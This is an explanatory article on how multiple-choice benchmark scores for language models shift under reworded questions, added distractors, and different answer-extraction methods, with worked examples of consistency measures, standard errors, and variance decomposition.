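# How language models' multiple-choice results change under reworded questions, added wrong options and coverage-based measures of uncertainty

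## What does a multiple-choice benchmark score measure?

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a computer can grade them exactly and easily. The usual result is the percentage of questions the model got right, based on one wording of each question and one list of options. To test how reliable that percentage is, researchers reword the questions, add wrong options, or replace the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate.

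A multiple-choice item has a stem (the question text), one correct option, and some wrong options, known as distractors. The standard example of a multiple-choice benchmark is the Massive Multitask Language Understanding test, or MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from freely available sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. One high-school mathematics item has the stem "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" and the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct option is 76. Anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends will get 75, while 22 and 23 are easy to dismiss. The item is therefore effectively a choice between 75 and 76, and its difficulty depends on which distractors its writers chose.

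### Reading an answer off a model

A student marks a letter on an answer sheet, but with a language model the evaluator has to decide what counts as the answer. There are three common ways to do this.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing up to five solved examples, then the stem and the lettered options, ending with "Answer:". The model assigned a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text), and the researchers took the most probable of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its answer. The probabilities of the four letters seldom sum to 1, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. Suppose the letters receive .400, .256, .096 and .048, which sum to .800. Dividing each by .800 gives the option probabilities, .50, .32, .12 and .06. Rescaling never changes which option is most probable, but it lets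 an evaluator compare confidence across questions.

Another method scores the full text of each option. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure as their widely used evaluation software, lm-eval, carries it out. The software appends an option's text y to the question x, reads off the probability the model gave to each successive token of y, and adds up the logarithms:

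log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. In the plain version of this method, the model scores each option separately as a continuation of the question, and the prompt doesn't list the options.

Log probabilities are never positive, so adding them up over an option's tokens tends to give long options low scores. For example, a one-token option with a log probability of −2.0 beats a four-token option whose tokens each get −0.7, because the second total is −2.8. If the scores are averaged per token, they become −2.0 and −0.7, and the longer option wins. Evaluators can divide the total by the option's length in tokens or in bytes. They can also subtract the log probability that the option has without the question, so that a phrase is not favored just for being common. Each of these choices is defensible, and each can change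 which option counts as the model's answer.

In the remaining method, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a letter. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, had models reason step by step and finish with a phrase of the form "the answer is (X)". The program searched for that phrase, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and if both searches failed it picked an option at random. A model that always ignored the format would still score about as well as random guessing. Biderman and colleagues point out that many companies' interfaces do not reveal the probabilities that the other two methods need, so evaluators of commercial models often have to use generated answers.

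Generation also lets a model reason before it answers, which can change the score considerably. On MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 89.28% with step-by-step reasoning in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI (*MMLU Pro*, 2026), and 77.6% when answering directly in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The two set-ups differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The same model's score on the same test can also depend on how its answers are read. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Google's Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by its written answers. A score such as "85% on MMLU" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the answers.

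### Accuracy, chance and sampling error

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Its natural zero point is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. This is 1/K for questions with K options, so it is 25% on MMLU and 10% on a ten-option test. On MMLU-Pro it is slightly above 10%, because 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options and the average is 9.47.

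The MMLU scores that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 only make sense when compared with chance. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. Untrained people recruited through a crowd-work site scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

Multiple-choice scores can reflect elimination as well as blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of choosing correctly from the rest without knowing the answer. Eltahir and colleagues measured the effect of elimination by pooling the options from several questions on related material and asking the model to match each question with its answer. When three MMLU-Pro questions shared a pool of 30 options, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.6%, while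 the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 42.6% to 25.0%. The longer, more awkward prompt probably doesn't explain the drop, because when the researchers filled pools of the same size with unrelated options on a reading-comprehension test, every text model did at least as well as under ordinary multiple choice. Elimination therefore seems to raise weak models' scores much more than strong ones'.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models could often pick the right answer to questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone, without seeing the question. The paper proposes instead to withhold the options, let the model write a free answer, and have a second model check it against the reference answer. Several models changed rank under this procedure. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore measures how often a model can tell the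 right option from the particular wrong ones offered. This overlaps with knowing the answer, but how much depends on the model and the wrong options.

Accuracy also carries sampling error, since a benchmark holds a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population of questions, and asks how far the score would move with a different draw. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy A on n questions is

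SE = √(A(1 − A) / n)

A model that gets 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 77.5% to 82.5%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and altered benchmarks break that assumption. If an evaluator writes four rewordings of each of 1,000 questions, the 5,000 results still represent only 1,000 independent draws, because a model that knows the answer to one version will probably know it for the others. To correct for this, Miller treats each group of related questions as a cluster. The mathematics test MGSM is similar to a set of rewordings because it repeats its problems in many languages. For one Anthropic model on that test, the standard error was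 0.86 points by the simple formula and 1.62 points with clustering.

When two sets of answers cover the same questions, Miller recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences. This usually gives a smaller error, because questions answered correctly in one set tend to be answered correctly in the other. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 original items and 75% on reworded versions, having lost 80 correct answers and gained 30, treating the two scores as unrelated gives the five-point drop a standard error of about 1.9 points. Using the 110 items that changed reduces it to about 1.0, which makes chance a much less plausible explanation for the drop.

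The standard error estimates how much a score would vary across other questions of the same kind, but no version of it accounts for the choice of wording or answer options. An accuracy of 80% on a million questions would have a tiny standard error and could still fall by several points if someone rephrased the questions.

### How close current models are to the ceiling

Scores on MMLU are no longer rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and Wang and colleagues found that the leading models of early to mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%, with GPT-4o at 87.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the strongest systems at or above the human baseline. The practical ceiling is also below 100% because some of the marked answers are wrong. Experts reviewing questions for MMLU-Pro found 350 such errors in questions taken from MMLU.

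MMLU-Pro was meant to restore some room for improvement at the top of the scale, and it did so for about two years. GPT-4o led at 72.6% when the test appeared in 2024. By September 1, 2026, Vals AI had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 92.38%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 91.59% and Claude Fable 5 with 91.50%. With 12,032 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point, so the 0.09-point gap between second and third place is too small to rank those two models. The simple formula for standard error is approximate here because Vals AI averages 14 subject scores. Different testers agree on the general level. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* has Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 89.8%, and Vals AI has it at 90.10%.

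Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it considers the scores saturated, meaning they are so high that the test no longer separates one model from another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, and more often in the older ones. One response is to write harder questions, but this is slow. Altering existing questions takes less work and can show differences between models whose scores on the original questions are almost the same.

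### One item in three versions

An invented item shows what such alterations can do. It asks "Which metal has the highest electrical conductivity at room temperature?" and offers A silver, B copper, C gold and D aluminium. Silver is correct, and copper is the tempting wrong answer. One altered version rewords the question as "At room temperature, which of these metals conducts electricity best?" Another keeps the original wording and adds six wrong options: iron, nickel, zinc, tungsten, platinum and tin. The option probabilities below are also invented, and no model produced them.

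| Version | A (silver, correct) | B (copper) | Other options | Option picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | .50 | .32 | C .12, D .06 | A |
| Reworded stem | .36 | .42 | C .14, D .08 | B |
| Six distractors added | .28 | .22 | eight options share .50, none above .10 | A |

Rewording the question changes the model's answer from silver to copper, which is marked wrong, even though the question still asks for the same fact. Silver's probability falls by .14 and copper's rises by .10, a modest shift that changes the answer only because the two were close to begin with. If silver had started at .70 and copper at .15, the same shift would have left silver ahead, .56 to .25, and accuracy would not have changed.

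The added distractors leave the answer correct but lower the model's confidence from .50 to .28. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because ten options now share a total probability of 1. Relative to chance, silver's probability has risen, from twice the chance level of .25 to 2.8 times the chance level of .10. But its lead over copper has shrunk from .18 to .06, so this version also moves the model closer to an error.

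Accuracy is 1 for the original question, 0 for the reworded version and 1 for the ten-option version. Where next-token probabilities are available, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of its correct option. This gives .50, .36 and .28, so the ten-option version scores lowest instead of the reworded one. A prediction set keeps every option that remains plausible, so it would also reflect copper's .32 in the original wording, which doesn't affect accuracy because silver has the highest probability.

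## How is consistency across rewordings measured?

In the silver example, rewording the stem changed the model's answer, but one item is weak evidence about a model. Evaluators therefore ask the model every question in a benchmark in each wording and compare its answers question by question. Researchers summarize this comparison in several ways and use the word "consistency" differently. In its plainest sense, it is the share of questions on which the model picks the same option in every variant, right or wrong. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it for how predictions vary across rephrasings among items of the same class. The paper's "sensitivity", which measures changes in prediction across rephrasings, is closer to the opposite of consistency in the plain sense.

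### The measures, worked on 100 questions

Suppose a benchmark has n questions and an evaluator asks each one in m variants. Let aᵢⱼ be the option the model picks for question i in variant j, and let cᵢ be the correct option. If the order of the options differs between variants, aᵢⱼ is the option's content, not its letter.

In an invented case, a model answers 100 questions in an original wording and a reworded one:

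| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Original: wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

On 9 of the 12 questions that the model gets wrong twice, it picks the same wrong option both times. On the other 3 it picks two different wrong options. The usual measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
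| Accuracy in variant j, Aⱼ | questions with aᵢⱼ = cᵢ, divided by n | 80% and 78% |
| Mean accuracy | (A₁ + … + Aₘ) / m | 79% |
| Worst-case accuracy | the smallest of A₁, …, Aₘ | 78% |
| All-variants accuracy | questions with aᵢ₁ = … = aᵢₘ = cᵢ, divided by n | 70% |
| Distinct answers, Dᵢ | number of different options among aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₘ | 1.21 on average |
| Consistency | questions with Dᵢ = 1, divided by n | 79% |
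| Pairwise agreement | matching pairs of answers divided by m(m − 1)/2, averaged over questions | 79% |
| Right-to-wrong changes | questions right in the original and wrong when reworded, divided by n | 10% |
| Wrong-to-right changes | questions wrong in the original and right when reworded, divided by n | 8% |

Accuracy falls by only two points because the 8 gains cancel most of the 10 losses. In general, A₂ − A₁ equals the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share. The sum of these shares is the share of marks that changed, here 18%. On three more questions, the model switches from one wrong option to another, which changes the answer but not the mark. In total, 21 answers differ, so consistency is 79%, which matches mean accuracy by coincidence. If the model had repeated its wrong answer on those three questions, consistency would have been 82% and every accuracy figure would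 have stayed the same.

Consistency is the sum of all-variants accuracy and the share of questions with one stable wrong answer, in this case 70% plus 9%. An evaluator can compute both consistency and pairwise agreement without an answer key. If the options stayed in the same order, a model that always picked option A would have perfect consistency but accuracy near chance.

The two accuracies don't show how many individual results changed. A model that scores 80% and 78% on 100 questions may have been right both times on as many as 78 questions or as few as 58, so anywhere from 2 to 42 answers could have changed between right and wrong. The two-point fall is also weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy, because its standard error is about 4.2 points under the question-by-question method that Miller recommends. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* reports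 the same pattern in real data, with stable accuracy across prompts on tests of false or invented answers, even though more than half of the responses changed between right and wrong on some benchmarks, such as the medical test Med-HALT.

Counting changes in each direction separately also helps readers avoid misinterpreting a drop in score. The model in the example started with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. After the rewording, 12.5% of the right answers became wrong and 40% of the wrong answers became right. A model that scores 95% can improve on only 5 questions in 100, so even random changes of answer will tend to lower its score.

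All of these measures register a change only when the model picks a different option. Where option probabilities are available, an evaluator can also measure how far the probabilities moved. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of option probabilities p and q with their midpoint r = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / rₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / rₖ)

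The divergence is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. It is about 0.015 between the two wordings of the silver question. If silver starts at .70, copper at .15, gold at .10 and aluminium at .05, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged but gives a slightly higher divergence of 0.017. Yang and colleagues found that per-question divergences had far more statistical power to detect real effects than the share of changed answers, which they call the flip rate.

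### Why the number of variants matters

A question counts as consistent only if the model's answers to all its variants match, so any question that is consistent over three variants is also consistent over the first two. The same reasoning applies to questions the model gets right in every variant. Adding a variant can therefore lower consistency and all-variants accuracy or leave them unchanged, but it can't raise them.

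Suppose the evaluator in the example adds a third wording. The model is right again on 66 of the 70 questions it got right twice, and repeats its wrong answer on 7 of the 9 stable errors. All-variants accuracy drops from 70% to 66% and consistency from 79% to 73%. Both would drop by the same amount even if the third wording were the easiest of the three and the model scored 85% on it by also answering 19 of the other 30 questions correctly.

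All-variants accuracy can fall steeply as variants are added. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each variant correctly, independently of the others, its all-variants accuracy would be 81% with two variants, 48% with seven and 35% with ten. Real figures fall more slowly because a model's answers to variants of the same question depend heavily on each other. Even so, a model with 60% all-variants accuracy over ten variants may be more consistent than one with 65% over three, and comparing them requires recomputing both scores on the same number of variants.

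Unlike consistency, pairwise agreement averages over pairs, so its expected value stays the same when variants are added, as long as they resemble the earlier ones. It is also more lenient. If a model gives the same answer to nine of a question's ten variants, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so the question scores 80% on pairwise agreement and zero on consistency.

### Published versions of the measures

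All-variants accuracy goes back at least to *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers shuffled the options, replaced their labels and turned questions into true-or-false form. They tested models of 6 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark. Answers to individual questions were unstable, especially in models below 30 billion parameters, and the researchers proposed "consistent accuracy" as a more reliable basis for ranking models.

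Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) instead used pairwise agreement, which they called the consistency rate, in *SCORE*, an evaluation framework from NVIDIA. They tested nine open models from 2024 on MMLU-Pro, using ten prompts. The prompts differed in their instructions and in the position of the question, but the wording of the question and its options stayed the same. Llama-3.1 70B and its predecessor, Llama-3 70B, had similar pairwise agreement (72.0% and 70.8%), although the newer model's mean accuracy was 6.6 points higher.

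One of the ten prompts, which told the model to "reply with only a single letter", produced far lower scores than the rest on every model. Mistral Large scored 49.9% with it and no lower than 59.2% with any other prompt. Nalbandyan and colleagues call this a curious phenomenon and leave the prompt out of their later analysis. The most likely explanation is that the instruction stopped models from reasoning before they answered. If so, the prompt changed the test conditions as well as the wording.

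Their results also show why worst-case accuracy is worth reporting. On AGIEval, a set of questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama-3 70B had nearly equal best scores across all the prompts, option orders and repeated runs, at 71.1% and 72.4%. Their worst scores were 60.6% and 68.8%, respectively.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, took the strict route with medical questions. They put each question to 11 models in seven forms:

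- the original four-option format
- the correct option always in position D
- no option labels
- Roman numerals as labels
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
- an open question without options, whose free-text answer a second model matches to one of the original options

ReCon is consistency over the seven forms, and ReAcc is all-variants accuracy. The accuracy column below gives the mean over all seven.

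| Model | Mean accuracy | ReCon | ReAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1% | 17.3% | 8.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

GPT-5-mini answers correctly 84.4% of the time but gets only 58.0% of questions right in all seven forms. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B are almost tied on accuracy but differ by 8.5 points on ReAcc. MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma-3-4B with medical training, has a lower ReAcc than the original, 3.3% against 6.3%.

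But much of the gap comes from a single form. A model's ReAcc cannot exceed its accuracy on the hardest form. GPT-5-mini scored between 80.8% and 90.6% on six of the forms but 64.1% on the "None of the provided options" form, so its ReAcc could not have been higher than 64.1%. On that form GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.5% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 55.2%, a difference of 8.3 points that accounts for nearly all of their difference in ReAcc. Noticing that the right answer is missing is arguably harder than choosing it from a list. A low ReAcc therefore partly reflects the difficulty of one of the seven tasks, and not all of the gap is random variation in a model's answers.

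The strict measure filters out some kinds of undeserved success. Cocchieri and colleagues also gave the three strongest models the options without the questions. They typically scored 40% to 50%, well above the 25% chance level, but on the questions from MedQA, a US medical licensing benchmark, their ReAcc was between 0.6% and 5.0%. The "None of the provided options" form again accounts for much of the drop, because a model given only the options has little basis for detecting that the right answer is missing.

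None of the seven forms is a reworded multiple-choice stem, and the researchers leave paraphrases to future work. ReMedQA and SCORE clearly define measures that can be used for rewordings, but their results are for changes to the format and the instructions.

### The noise floor

A model may change its answer to an identical question because it usually picks each token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token and give the same reply every time. The noise floor is the share of answers that change when an evaluator repeats the identical question. Only changes beyond that share can be attributed to rewording.

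Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent identical prompts to five models ten times at that setting. On MMLU's 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 50. It was right at least once on 88 questions and right every time on 44, with a median accuracy of 69%. On public relations questions, it gave ten identical answers 92.7% of the time. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its answers were identical every time, which suggests that the variation comes from how commercial services process many requests at once. Longer replies were less stable.

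Models' answers can vary even when the question stays the same, and how much they vary depends on how the evaluator reads them. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) had models begin with the answer letter and stop after three tokens. They asked each question in MMLU-Redux, a re-checked subset of MMLU, ten times, and counted a question as stable if at least nine answers matched. Llama-3.3-70B was stable on 98% of questions at temperature 0.3 and 94% at temperature 1.0. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was stable on 79% and 50%, though its overall accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points from run to run. Mixtral-8x7B was stable on 99% of questions at temperature 0.3, but in tests by Atil and colleagues it gave ten identical answers on only 7% of the college mathematics questions. The looser criterion and easier mix of subjects in Pinhanez and Cavalin's study explain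 some of that difference, but a model also has many more chances to diverge when it writes a long reply than when it prints a letter.

Nalbandyan and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison of prompt effects with noise, because they also ran each model five times on one fixed prompt at temperature 0.7. Pairwise agreement suits the purpose, since it doesn't matter that there were ten prompts and only five repeated runs. These are the MMLU-Pro figures for six of the models:

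| Model | Agreement across ten prompts | Agreement across five repeated runs | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79.8% | 83.3% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 72.0% | 74.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 72.2% | 86.9% | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47.9% | 54.4% | 6.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.7% | 47.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 49.1% | 92.5% | 43.4 |

Mistral Nemo's answers varied a lot across prompts, but they varied just as much when the prompt stayed the same. Qwen-2 7B gave almost identical answers each time on a fixed prompt and changed about half of them when the prompt changed. Agreement across prompts alone would have made the two models look similar. The comparison is rough, because sampling at temperature 0.7 adds randomness and may overstate the noise in the prompt runs. Consistency is also a much stricter measure than pairwise agreement. In the repeated runs of Llama-3.1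 405B, 83.3% of pairs matched, but only 73.4% of questions got the same answer in all five runs.

To tell whether a specific change matters, such as a patient's gender, an evaluator also needs to know how often answers change under paraphrasing alone. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in 919 MedQA questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. Without the paraphrasing result, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

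Many published consistency figures come without a noise floor, a measure of how much results vary when the same test is repeated. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each form once, with the reasoning models at their default temperatures, so some of the instability in ReCon may be variation that would appear even if the wording stayed the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which ran everything three times, says of benchmarks graded by a language model that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

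### Separating the variance of questions, wordings and runs

A score can differ from the one an evaluator would get with other questions, other wordings or another run. Statisticians separate these sources with generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that dates from the early 1970s. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the idea to altered benchmarks. Each answer is marked 1 or 0, and the variance of the marks splits into three parts:

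total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of the same question + variance between runs of the same wording

In the 100-question example the overall mean is .79, so the total variance is .79 × .21 = .1659. Averaged over the two wordings, 70 questions score 1, 18 score ½ and 12 score 0. The variance of these averages is .1209, and the remaining .0450 is variance within questions. About 73% of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and 27% from the same question getting different marks under the two wordings. With a single run per wording, that 27% also includes run-to-run noise, which is why *Brittlebench* treats its own figure for wording as an upper bound.

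The within-question variance has two parts. The two wordings have accuracies of .80 and .78, each .01 from the mean, so the variance due to one wording being harder overall is .0001. The other .0449 comes from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. These effects cancel in the benchmark average, so 18 marks can change while accuracy moves by two points.

Each part shrinks in a different way. If an evaluator asks n questions in m wordings, the squared standard error of the average score is

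SE² = σ²(questions)/n + σ²(wordings)/m + σ²(questions × wordings)/(n × m)

with run-to-run noise included in the last term. Take round values close to those of the example: .12, .0001 and .045. With 100 questions and one wording, the standard error is 4.2 points, and using ten wordings lowers it only to 3.5, because the small number of questions is the main problem. With 10,000 questions and one wording it is 1.1 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Ten wordings cut that to 0.5. More questions can't reduce the second term at all, so on a large benchmark a few extra wordings are worth more than thousands of extra questions.

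A rewording that lowers every model's score by three points leaves their ranking intact, but one that raises one model's score and lowers another's can reverse it. In that case, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability*, the models' standing depends on the prompt instead of on their ability. The chapter defines reliability as the share of score variance that comes from real differences between models. In its simulation, the effects of prompt changes largely cancelled across models on a long, fixed benchmark. A simulation can't establish that real models respond so evenly, and the very different sensitivities of Mistral Nemo and Qwen-2 7B are a reason to doubt it.

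The arithmetic also assumes that every wording tests the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. The ten prompts of Nalbandyan and colleagues don't meet this standard because only some ask for step-by-step work, and neither do the seven forms in ReMedQA, which use several answer formats. Faulty rewordings that change a question's correct answer also fail to test the same thing.

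### How many wordings are enough

Nobody can test every possible wording, so an evaluator has to decide how many to sample. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, call a sample of n variants reliable if its results are unlikely to stray far from those of the full set of meaning-preserving variants:

P(|μ(sample) − μ(all variants)| > ε) < δ

Here μ is the mean accuracy over the variants, and the researchers apply the same condition to the variance. They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so that the mean accuracy of a reliable sample is within one percentage point of the true mean at least 90% of the time.

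The true mean is unknown, so the evaluator estimates it by averaging a reference model's scores on N = 100 random variants of the benchmark. For each smaller number n, the evaluator computes how far the average scores on subsets of n variants fall from this estimate, then discards the lowest and highest 5% of these deviations. The required number of variants, n*, is the smallest n for which all remaining deviations are within ε. Every model in the comparison then answers n* variants, and the evaluator reports the median and spread of the scores.

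Lior and colleagues tried this on MMLU and two other benchmarks with five models from 2024 and early 2025. On MMLU they varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, the labels and the separators between options, but did not change the question stems. The variance of accuracy across variants was .0002 or less for four of the models, a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. For DeepSeek-V3 it was .0031, or 5.6 points, around a mean accuracy of 75%. The required number of variants differed between models and between benchmarks. Finding this number can be expensive, and the reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, cost $420 to run. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit on the number, so a cheaper model may be enough for planning.

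If scores across variants are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the required number of variants is roughly (1.645 × s / ε)². That is 6 variants for s = 1.4 points and 84 for DeepSeek-V3's 5.6 points. The subset procedure would return only about 46 for DeepSeek-V3, because as n approaches 100, the subsets contain nearly all the variants that define the "true" mean and are bound to agree with it. When this method gives a large n*, that number is probably too small, so an evaluator should raise N and repeat the estimate.

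Lior and colleagues advise evaluators who can't run n* variants to run fewer and report a wider margin. With ten variants, DeepSeek-V3's mean accuracy on MMLU would have a margin of about 2.9 points either way, which is larger than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

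## How much does accuracy change when questions are reworded?

Most of the variants described so far changed the instructions or the answer format but not the question stem. In the largest test of reworded stems, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to reword each of almost 53,000 questions five times, then gave the originals and the rewordings to 34 models. The questions come from six benchmarks with four options per question: MMLU, three sets of science questions (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ), the reading test RACE, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

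The models range from 560 million to more than 100 billion parameters, and the newest date from November 2024. Each model saw the question without worked examples, with the options numbered 1 to 4 and always in the same order. Its answer was the number it gave the highest probability as the next token. Nothing in this method is random, so repeating a run should change the results very little.

On average across the models, 70% to 85% of questions got the same answer in all six wordings, depending on the benchmark. Between 1.6% and 4.8% got three different answers, and fewer than 1% got all four possible answers.

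That average includes six models whose answers probably did not depend on the question. Falcon-7B-Instruct, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct and two versions of BLOOM have identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, and two other models differ from them by one point on one benchmark. Random guessing would not produce this pattern, because on the study's 18,957 MMLU questions it would nearly always score within 0.6 points of 25%, and all six models scored 23%. They most likely chose the same option number every time, so their score is the share of questions with the correct option in that position. If all six did this, they never changed their answers, and the other 28 models changed theirs on about 18% to 36% of questions.

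### How far accuracy fell

Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 alternative versions of each benchmark, choosing one of each question's six wordings at random. They then checked whether each model's original score was above, inside or below the middle half of its 1,000 new scores. On MMLU, the original score was above this range for 28 models, inside it for 5 and below it for 1. The other benchmarks gave similar results. The six models that did not clearly lose accuracy on MMLU may be the same six that seem to have picked one answer position throughout, whose scores rewording could not lower. If so, the original wording favored every model that was really answering the questions.

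These counts show the direction of the change but give little idea of its size. On a benchmark of 14,000 questions, the random choice of wording barely changes the total score. With a within-question variance of .045, as in the 100-question example, the middle half of the scores would span only about a quarter of a point, so a model's original score could be above that range even if rewording lowered its accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. The averages give a better idea of the size. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the reworded ones, whether the researchers used the first rewording or the fifth. The two averages may not cover exactly the same questions, so the five-point drop is approximate.

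Accuracy fell by similar amounts in smaller tests. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to reword questions from four MMLU subjects sentence by sentence. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used 599 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, about half from its easy set and half from its harder one. Two 7-billion-parameter models each answered questions that the other had reworded.

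| Test | Model | Questions | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | four MMLU subjects | −6.6 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | same | −5.6 |
| | GLM-3 Turbo | same | −3.7 |
| | Llama-3 8B | same | −3.4 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | same | −2.8 |
| | Mistral-7B v0.2 | same | −2.6 |
| Navarro Carranza | Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | −6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | −7 |
| | Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC-Easy | −10 |
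| | Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC-Challenge | −6 |

The accuracy drops on ARC are less certain than they look. Mistral-7B's drop from 75% to 69% on ARC-Challenge has a standard error of about 3.7 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing the scores question by question would probably give a smaller error, but Navarro Carranza reports only that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, without giving the counts. A manual check also found that some rewordings had added or dropped information.

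Li and colleagues' abstract gives a much larger figure, an overestimate of 25.8 points for GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered 81.3% of the original questions correctly, but only 55.5% correctly both in their original form and in a version that combined rewording with five format changes. Those changes included reversing the options, relabeling them and putting them before the question. Rewording alone lowered the score by 6.6 points.

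The net falls in accuracy also understate how many answers changed, because some went from wrong to right. Rewording turned about 12% of GPT-4 Turbo's right answers wrong, and 35% of Mistral-7B's. Yet Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by only 2.6 percentage points, because almost as many of its wrong answers became right.

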